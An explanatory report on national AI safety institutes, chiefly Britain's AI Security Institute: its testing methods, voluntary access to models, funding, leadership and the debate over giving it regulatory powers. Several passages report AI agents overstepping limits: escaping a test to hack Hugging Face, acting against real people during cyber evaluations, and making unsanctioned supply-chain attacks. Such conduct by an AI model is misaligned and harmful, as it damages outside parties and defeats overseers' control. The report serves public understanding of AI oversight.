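# National AI safety institutes: their mandates, their relations with one another, and the professions that should assess AI risks

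## What national AI safety institutes are for

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that tests advanced artificial intelligence, researches its risks and advises the state. Few of these bodies can order a company to do anything. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024, and by that October seven jurisdictions had an institute or a similar body. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI).

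The institutes work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Because these models are general-purpose, one that drafts letters may also be able to find weak points in a hospital's computer network.

### Why governments wanted testers of their own

The UK government set up a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and turned it into a permanent institute at the summit. It explained why to Parliament in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Developers ran their own safety tests, but they had no common standard, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Some tests also require knowledge that states keep secret. For example, to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps defeat most people who try. Ministers also accepted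 that they could not regulate AI well without understanding it. The institute was meant to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances.

The reasoning holds up, except that an outside tester needs access to the model, and in 2023 only the developer could provide it. At Bletchley, a number of governments and the leading companies agreed that it was important to test the next generation of models together, but the companies gave access voluntarily. The British government no longer relied on the developers' word, but it now needed their cooperation to test the models.

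### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the standard description of the early institutes, groups the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies concerned with the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. The paper identifies three functions (research, standards, and international or domestic cooperation) and one activity, evaluation, that was part of all three. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

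The institutes' research is mainly about finding better ways to test AI systems. It also includes work on the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their standards work includes guidance documents, such as the American draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, and Japan's work matching its guidelines for business to an American risk framework. Cooperation covers joint testing and the exchange of methods, partly through a network of institutes that governments announced in Seoul in May 2024. The British founding paper added a duty to pass findings to policymakers and regulators, which makes advising government a separate function.

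No institute gave all of these functions equal attention. By October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial evaluations. Japan's institute had said it would not do its own research and development and planned to draw on tests from abroad.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose a model can break into hospital networks that run out-of-date software. To use invented numbers, if the chance of such an attack on one hospital is 1 in 100 a year, and an attack would force it to cancel 2,000 operations, the expected loss is 20 operations a year. If the hospital then updates its software and the chance falls to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss falls to 2. The update cuts the risk to a tenth without changing the model, which is the hazard.

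Evaluations mostly measure the hazard. Risk also depends on who wants to attack, what defences they meet and how many people get hurt, and testers cannot determine these by examining the model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that test results do not become risk assessments without careful modelling of the routes to harm. The institute chooses what to test by starting with the gravest possible harms, which gives severity more weight than simply multiplying the factors would.

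### One evaluation in outline

The British procedure is the best documented. The evaluators first ask the developer for a version of the model without its trained refusals, a way to switch safeguards off, and the ability to train the model further. They also ask for regular talks with the developer's testers and a guarantee that the developer will not log the test questions. When a developer grants all this before launch, the institute has pre-deployment access.

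An institute next chooses which models and risks to test. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, said that it could not test every release and chose models by rough signs of danger, such as how much computing power a developer had used in training and how widely the model would be available. Its first list of risks covered four areas: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. For each risk, the evaluators map how a capability could lead to harm and design the test to match. For example, a test of whether a model could help an inexperienced criminal should use questions worded as such a person would ask them.

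The evaluators write the methods and even a draft of the report before they receive the model, because the time before a launch is short. Testing then goes in tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated question sets and tasks | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual attempts to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
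| Elevated | Full expert "red-teaming" (specialists trying to get harmful help), and sometimes trials comparing people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as web search | Several weeks |

A model with a worrying result in one tier of tests moves up to the next. The weakness is that a model that passes the first tier by mistake never undergoes the slower tests. In 2024, the AI Security Institute called this an open scientific question and described the tiers as an ideal it had not yet reached.

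The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a test in which a model from the American developer Anthropic attacked a simulated company network. A full takeover required 32 steps, which the testers estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. But the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers would not say whether it could break into a well-defended system.

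That reservation is now somewhat weaker. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with stronger security controls in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do without those safeguards, not what an ordinary user could do with the public version.

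Such testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October under tighter controls.

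An institute gives its findings to the developer, before launch if time allows, so that engineers can repair safeguards. It also gives ministers and officials what they need for policy, and may publish a version of the findings. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. OpenAI's own account of the testing, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has two sections on AISI's evaluations. AISI's fuller account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), came out on 28 September and reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

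The developer then decides whether to release a model. AISI disclaims responsibility for that decision and does not declare systems safe. Other bodies may act on the same findings in their own fields. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

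### Regulators, standards bodies, investigators and auditors

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce binding rules, demand information and impose penalties. According to its founding paper, the British institute is not a regulator, and its evaluations are not pass/fail tests. The European Union's AI Office also tests models, but CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that it enforces binding law as well, the EU's AI Act.

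Araujo and colleagues give the case for keeping the two jobs apart: a body without powers can stay small and quick, hire scientists, keep out of political fights and get on with the companies it depends on. They also give the opposite case, that rules would be technically sounder if the people who understood the models wrote and enforced them. They observe that companies probably opened their models to the early institutes partly because they feared harder rules if they refused. If so, the first argument is more complicated, because an institute without powers gets some of its influence from the prospect of a future regulator and loses that influence when new law looks unlikely.

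Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write agreed technical rules through slow, inclusive procedures. A safety institute can supply these bodies with tested methods. The distinction between the two is least clear in the United States, where the government placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

National AI safety institutes do most of their work before harm occurs, whereas accident investigators start after something has gone wrong and work back to the causes. Nuclear power and aviation owe much of their safety to systems for investigating accidents, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 literature review, finds that researchers are studying these systems as templates for dealing with AI accidents and near misses. Institutes also differ from private auditors, who work for paying clients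 and may certify that a product meets a standard. AISI does not work for paying clients, and it does not certify products because it considers the science of evaluation too young to support a certificate.

### Early criticisms

Some critics of the first wave of institutes thought "safety" was too narrow. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that developers could game the tests, that the tests covered bias and fairness poorly, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a school or a clinic. They also called for regulators with the power to block unsafe releases, as IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports. Industry-minded critics, mainly in the United States, complained that institutes neglected innovation and national competitiveness.

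The charge about bias only partly fits the British institute's early work. In one of its first experiments, the institute asked a language model for career advice for invented teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the parents were described as affluent and 13% of the time when they were described as less affluent. The objection about isolation is harder to answer because it concerns the method rather than the list of topics.

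Other critics asked whether the institutes duplicated existing bodies. They argued that standards organisations already had expertise and legitimacy, that the United Nations already included China and the developing countries, and that each additional institute running the same general tests would add less knowledge. Araujo and colleagues answered that the older organisations were often too slow for AI, that institutes could specialise, and that a second line of defence has some value. They also noted that specialising makes it harder to pass sensitive findings between a research body in one country and a regulator in another.

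The institutes' closeness to industry has worried people from the start. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says AISI has gained more access to unreleased models than any other independent body, but warns that the same closeness makes capture by the companies more likely and weakens the willingness to enforce.

### Six choices in designing an institute

Much of this disagreement is about choices a government makes when it founds an institute: its purpose, legal basis, power to obtain models and place in government, what it publishes, and whom it hires.

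An institute's purpose determines which harms it considers. France gave innovation more weight than the first wave of institutes had. Britain instead narrowed its institute's public mandate to serious security risks in 2025, which put civil society's concerns out of scope, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

An institute's mandate defines what it must do and may not do, and can rest on a statute or a minister's decision. Ministers can quickly create or redirect an institute. A statute is more stable, but it does not necessarily include the power to compel firms. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes Japan's 2025 AI law as letting the government request information and disclose noncompliance, with no fines or criminal penalties for private firms.

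The power to obtain models is a separate matter, and its importance became clear in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI could rely only on the companies' goodwill to counter that request.

An institute's place in government affects whom it answers to and what it can learn from the agencies around it. Britain put its institute directly inside the science and technology ministry, the United States put its own in a standards agency under the Commerce Department, and Japan chose an information-technology agency under its economy ministry.

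Every institute has to balance openness against secrecy when deciding what to publish. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential because anyone who knew them could manipulate the results. It also withholds commercial and national-security material. It publishes selected findings and releases its testing software, Inspect, for free. Outsiders can therefore read some of what AISI found, but often cannot check how it reached those findings.

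The expertise of an institute's staff limits which hazards it can recognise. The first institutes competed for well-known machine-learning researchers, but soon needed expertise beyond computer science. For its early cyber work, the British institute brought in specialists from the security firm Trail of Bits, who broke an attack into separate tasks and scored a model on each. It put Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, in charge of its work on social effects, with behavioural and social scientists on the team. Automated tests also rely on experts in chemistry or biology, who write the marking schemes that one model uses to grade another's answers.

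## The UK AI Security Institute: testing without legal powers

By July 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), which housed it at the time. No law required developers to hand over any of these models. AISI gets models by agreement, so it has to be useful to the companies whose models it tests as well as to ministers.

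### From safety to security

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him AI was improving ever faster, at a pace that surprised even them, and would deeply affect employment, national security and the work of the state. The companies whose models AISI would test thus helped make the case for creating it, which may be one reason ministers expected voluntary access to work.

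The institute's founding document, published in November 2023, was a policy paper, so a later government could change the remit without passing a law. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, changed it in February 2025. *AI Security Institute*, a written statement from DSIT to Parliament, argued that only countries with a deep understanding of AI could build what their citizens would need, and that the state had a duty to defend the democratic way of life.

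The change made crime and national security central to the institute's work. In Security Matters magazine, Sims quoted AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, on a new criminal misuse team and a closer partnership with the national security community. Hogarth added that the institute had focused on security "from the start", which is only partly right. Its first list of risks, in 2023, included cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, but also effects on society, and the early experiment on career advice for richer and poorer teenagers had little to do with security.

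By October 2025 the official list of priorities was shorter and did not mention bias or fairness. A peer asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. In her reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra named cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as examples of the most serious emerging risks.

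AISI kept some of its research on society. It has since published a large study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, and its research agenda includes "societal resilience". Persuasion is clearly relevant to security because a hostile state could use it. It is less clear where a test for class bias in career advice would now fit.

The concern that people might lose control of AI systems remained after the renaming. Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AISI was studying abilities that could help a model evade human control, and models' tendency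 to act against their developers' intentions. It was also supporting outside research through the Alignment Project, a funding consortium with up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow human goals.

### Who runs AISI, and where it sits

AISI's website still describes it as part of DSIT, but the government abolished that department in the summer of 2026. Narayan now works across the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government from the centre, and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Commons science committee addressed him at both in its letter of 4 September, published as House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

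It is unclear whether AISI now formally belongs to the Cabinet Office or the business department. The Cabinet Office announced AISI's most recent senior appointment, which suggests that political direction comes from the centre of government. But the committee that scrutinises the business department has taken a close interest in AISI. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to press for a meeting. It had first asked in July, and nobody had confirmed the request until that week. No statute sets out AISI's duties to Parliament, so it answers to MPs mainly through ministers, and a change of department can leave it unclear which committee should scrutinise it.

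The leadership has also changed quickly. Adam Beaumont signed AISI's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) as director a few months after he arrived. De Zoete held the post by the following September, and by November he and Nate Burnikell were both signing as directors.

The Civil Service's undated job advertisement, *Director AISI*, describes two equal heads. The Chief Research Officer leads on scientific direction and technical capability, and the Director leads on policy, national security and operations. They share responsibility for strategy and reputation. This arrangement should make it harder for officials to soften a technical finding before it reaches a minister, because the Chief Research Officer has equal standing with the Director. The Director also has to secure the cooperation of AI companies "while maintaining independence and public trust". Unlike a regulator's chief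 executive, the Director has no legal powers to fall back on if those aims conflict.

Jade Leung connects AISI with the Cabinet Office's AI Taskforce, a different body from the 2023 taskforce that became AISI. She was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists her new posts as Vice-Chair of AISI and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her two government roles allow her to raise AISI's concerns in the taskforce, but they don't create a line of command between the two bodies, and the link could weaken if she left.

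### Access by agreement

DSIT reported in July 2026 that AISI had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI has also signed a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on joint research. Such memoranda usually record the parties' intentions and are not legally binding. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill, and that only legislation would change that.

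The agreements have given AISI early access to some very capable systems. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. AISI deliberately runs its cyber tests under permissive conditions. It has switched off some of a model's safety filters and allowed the model to access the open internet.

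Companies benefit from letting AISI test their models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which developers can fix before criminals or journalists find them. The testers also have access to government knowledge of weapons and hostile states. Companies therefore have reason to cooperate even when they expect no new regulation, though not to show AISI everything.

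AISI may therefore see only what its agreements allow. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The missing measures included statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and on companies' internal use of models, and mandatory incident reporting. AISI can thus examine a model thoroughly before launch and still have no legal right to learn what it did during months of internal use. This is the main reason for proposals to give AISI statutory powers.

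Two events in 2026 strained the voluntary arrangement. In July several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. In a letter to Narayan, the science committee asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after the hack. In September the White House asked that American testers go first, and AISI then waited 17 days to regain its access.

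Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI must be useful even without privileged access. They suggest that it help build a British market in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for customers. AISI's testing software, Inspect, could become the market's common tool. AISI could also help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing and certification bodies, could certify the firms that met them. Certifying that a firm tests competently avoids a difficulty with AISI's own work, because it claims less than certifying that a model is safe. But these roles would take AISI beyond security research, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen its mandate deliberately.

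They also want AISI to take on harder research problems, such as how to verify what AI developers are doing and how to trace the actions of AI agents. They argue that Britain belongs to neither AI superpower and could act as an honest broker. They warn against spreading the technical staff too thinly, for example by becoming a research funder, but AISI already funds outside research through the Alignment Project.

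### What AISI publishes

AISI's broadest publication is the Frontier AI Trends Report. The government's announcement of the first edition, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes it as a public assessment based on two years of tests in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* lists some of the findings. In 2025, a model for the first time completed a cyber task that requires up to ten years' experience from a human expert. Models outperformed researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry. They also helped people without training succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done.

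The laboratory finding matters most for judging risk, because a model that helps a novice complete a practical task removes an obstacle that used to stop people. A high score on a knowledge test shows only that a model has facts that a determined person could often find elsewhere. A report on trends also suits AISI's position with the companies, because AISI can use it to warn the public about a whole generation of models without singling out one supplier.

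In 2026, AISI compared the cyber abilities of leading open-weight and closed models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so anyone can download and run it, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's computers. AISI turned the test scores into a measure a minister can use, the number of months by which open models lagged behind closed ones. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

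The midpoint of the range thus fell from 8 months to 5.5. A company can block a customer who misuses a closed model, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and its users can remove the safeguards. The gap roughly measures how long defenders have after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before it reaches one that nobody controls. A hospital trust that takes six months to replace vulnerable software may have enough time with a lead of 8 months, but not with 5.5.

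The figure is approximate. The latest estimate rests on two open models, and the result of a cyber test also depends on how much computing power the testers let a model use, as AISI pointed out in a July 2026 briefing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's advice to always interpret a risk estimate alongside the computing power used to produce it, because tests that allow little computing power can make a model look weaker than it is. If extra computing power helps closed models more than open ones, or the reverse, the gap in months will change with the amount allowed. The direction of the trend is probably more reliable than the exact number of months.

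AISI has also published an account of a serious failure of its own, the July 2026 incident in which agents it was testing acted against real people. According to the *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July. The agents had been working on a single cyber challenge, which AISI had run 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it and released a summary and a full technical report a week later.

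AISI disclosed the incident promptly and in more detail than it usually gives about its tests, but it carried out the investigation itself. The permissive conditions that make its cyber tests informative also made the incident possible. MPs have since listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British law.

### Money, pay and recruitment

The June 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money came from a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan. Highways Magazine reports that the settlement covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share covers the same period, the institute has about £60 million a year.

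AISI has about 200 staff. It calls the 100 or more in technical posts the largest government technical team in the world working on AI safety and security. A later advertisement, AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, offers its director a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. Even if all 200 staff earned the maximum, salaries would come to £32.5 million a year, a little over half of the estimated annual budget. The real salary bill must be well below that, which leaves a large part of the budget for computing power, research grants and other costs. Testing accounts for part of this need because, according to AISI's own advice, the most informative tests may also be the most expensive.

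The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for a much wider set of purposes, including tests of frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and local councils. The government has not said how much of this is for AISI. The money is separate from the fund of up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT set up in November 2025 to back British AI firms.

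AISI pays less than the private sector, so it has had to compete for staff on speed and the appeal of the work. Leung told The Star that she worried about how fast the technology moves compared with governments. Recruitment was one example of this gap. The companies AISI competes with can take a specialist from application to first day in a week, while civil service rules normally require fair and open competition, which takes longer.

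Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the civil service, can exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. AISI approached the Commission in 2024. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting pilot of "Class Approvals", in which the Commission approved a type of role in advance, set conditions on how AISI would fill it, and let AISI make a small number of appointments within those limits. Candidates still went through several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on its use of the approvals, and the Commission expanded the pilot before extending the method to other organisations.

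These posts can be senior. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a Head of Testing whom AISI appointed for 24 months under the exception for temporary staff. Fixed terms help AISI to borrow people from industry and universities who would not want a civil service career, but a Head of Testing on a two-year term may leave just after learning how each developer works. The Commission publishes a list of such appointments every six months, which gives outsiders some check on who is appointed without open competition, although the list omits people whose names are confidential.

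### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter the next day, and it appeared as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter contained their judgement about where AI as a whole was heading, whereas AISI had until then mostly told the public what particular models could do.

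De Zoete and Burnikell were concerned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which could lead to "recursive" self-improvement, in which each system develops a better successor without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that present safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

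AISI is better placed to make the last of these points than the first. It tests safeguards directly and has found many that fail. But a company knows best how much of its research its own models now carry out, and AISI has no right to inspect it. Burnham seems to have recognised this. On 28 November he asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research and how much the pace of progress worried them, and he planned to speak to Altman soon afterwards.

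Burnham set out his response on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
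- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other governments. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries already wanted to learn from AISI after its evaluation of Claude Mythos (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). But drafting standards and helping other governments will draw on the same 100 or so technical staff who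 test the models.

The third guardrail describes work AISI already does when companies allow it. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but did not announce any requirement to accept. For now, the government's response to a warning about losing control of AI still relies on voluntary cooperation. The G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

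The success of any compact would also depend on which countries joined. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek global guardrails but argues that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. AISI's comparison of cyber abilities helps explain why. The two open models that had come within 4 to 7 months of the frontier were both from China, and American companies own most of the leading closed models.

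## Whether Britain's institute should become a regulator

AISI may find that a model is dangerous, but no British law gives it or any other body a general power to stop the model's release. Since 2024, ministers, MPs and campaigners have disagreed about whether such a power should exist and whether the people who test the models should also hold it.

### The law that ministers promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month repeated the aim but did not include a bill. Kyle, as technology secretary, said Labour would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. Ministers also promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one, according to *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal by ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on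 advanced AI. ControlAI cites the promise in support of a regulator, but a statute could equally make AISI permanent and leave its role advisory.

Keir Starmer's government never introduced the bill. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a speaker complained that ministers had promised to regulate in a parliamentary session that was now nearly over (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Companies were preparing for possibly heavy rules without knowing what they would be. The session ended without a law. When peers debated the subject again on 4 June, one attributed the delay to fear of impeding growth, but pointed out that ministers were legislating on cyber security anyway (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

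By then the government had settled on a different approach. Answering a parliamentary question in April about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan said that the vast majority of AI needed regulation "at the point of use" and that AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions (Parallel Parliament). Such rules mostly apply to the hospitals, banks and employers that buy AI models, whereas the 2024 promise concerned the companies that make them.

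### What MPs demanded in autumn 2026

Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. In each, people had left an AI agent to work on a task for hours or days, and it had done things they did not intend. Two days later Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Kelly counted a second refusal within the month.

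The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry on 13 October. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the committee put their evidence to four large developers. AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials.

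The committee published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later, on 18 November. The report praised AISI's work but objected that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI finds a danger and the developer disagrees, the developer's view prevails.

The table pairs each of the report's ten gaps with the kind of body that could close it. These pairings are inferred, and the committee did not make them itself.

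| Gap | Who could close it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Ministers and Parliament |
| No statutory power to obtain models | Parliament, for AISI or a regulator to use |
| No independent verification of safety claims | AISI or other qualified testers |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | A regulator |
| No proof of safety before release | Developers, with a tester to review it |
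| No mandatory incident reporting | A regulator or another body that receives reports |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A regulator |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | A regulator |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Parliament and the courts |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Parliament and employment tribunals |

AISI's existing skills fit only a few of these rows. Most of the others need someone who can give orders, and the first needs a political decision. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A regulator without agreed thresholds would have to settle those disagreements case by case.

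The power to stop a model would also be limited. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could keep a closed model from British customers, but it could not halt training abroad. An order to stop a model would come too late once its developer had published the weights, which is why irreversible release is a separate gap.

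As well as a regulator, the committee proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, new criminal offences for misuse and an international convention. The duty on developers would cover dangers that no tester had thought to look for, much as British employers must protect their workers from hazards that no inspector has listed.

### Leaving AISI as an adviser

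The main argument against making AISI a regulator is that developers may then show it less. A developer that shares an unfinished model also reveals the model's weaknesses, which it may be reluctant to do with an official who can fine it or block the launch. American aviation had the same problem in the 1970s, so its regulator arranged for NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect their confidential reports of mistakes.

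Anthropic's work with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, partly supports this argument. METR has no legal powers, yet Anthropic gave it internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

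Anthropic had been candid with METR, but it still decided what Parliament could see. It removed commercially sensitive material from the published report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted version, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote back the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

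An adviser can also change its tests without waiting for legislation. In his September statement, Narayan cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would become about five times as long (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3) while a bill that took 12 months was being passed. The most recent models were already well ahead of the trend. Such rapid change is a good reason to keep technical limits out of the statute and let someone update them, but a weaker reason to have no statute.

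An adviser without regulatory powers can still be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to SCL's summary, a report on large language models by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture. AISI needs access to the companies' next models, so it has a reason to soften its criticism of the current ones.

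A case at another public body shows how close government and the AI companies have become. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, chaired ARIA, an agency that funds ambitious research. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he planned to join Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, explained that officials had agreed safeguards in August so that he could stay, including his withdrawal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in a House of Commons letter of 4 September. Clifford decided to resign two days later. Officials had thought the conflict manageable until the appointment became public. If Britain had an AI regulator, they would have to make the same judgement about its staff, and its decisions could be worth far more to a company.

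The advisory design has an advantage in accountability in principle, because elected ministers make the decisions, but it works less well in practice. Byrne's Business and Trade Committee complained that when AISI finally offered it a meeting, the date fell in a recess when its members were away. Without a law, ministers who receive a warning from AISI can do little more than ask the company to act on it.

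### Turning AISI into the regulator

ControlAI wants AISI to become an independent regulator of frontier models. The proposal would place it under DSIT, so it would now need a different parent department. Its main tool would be a system of three licences:

- A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. It would have to submit plans for reducing the risks, including procedures for shutting the system down.
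- A cloud company or data centre would need a compute licence if it could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. It would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were.
- A developer would need an application licence to build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown, with advice from a scientific group.

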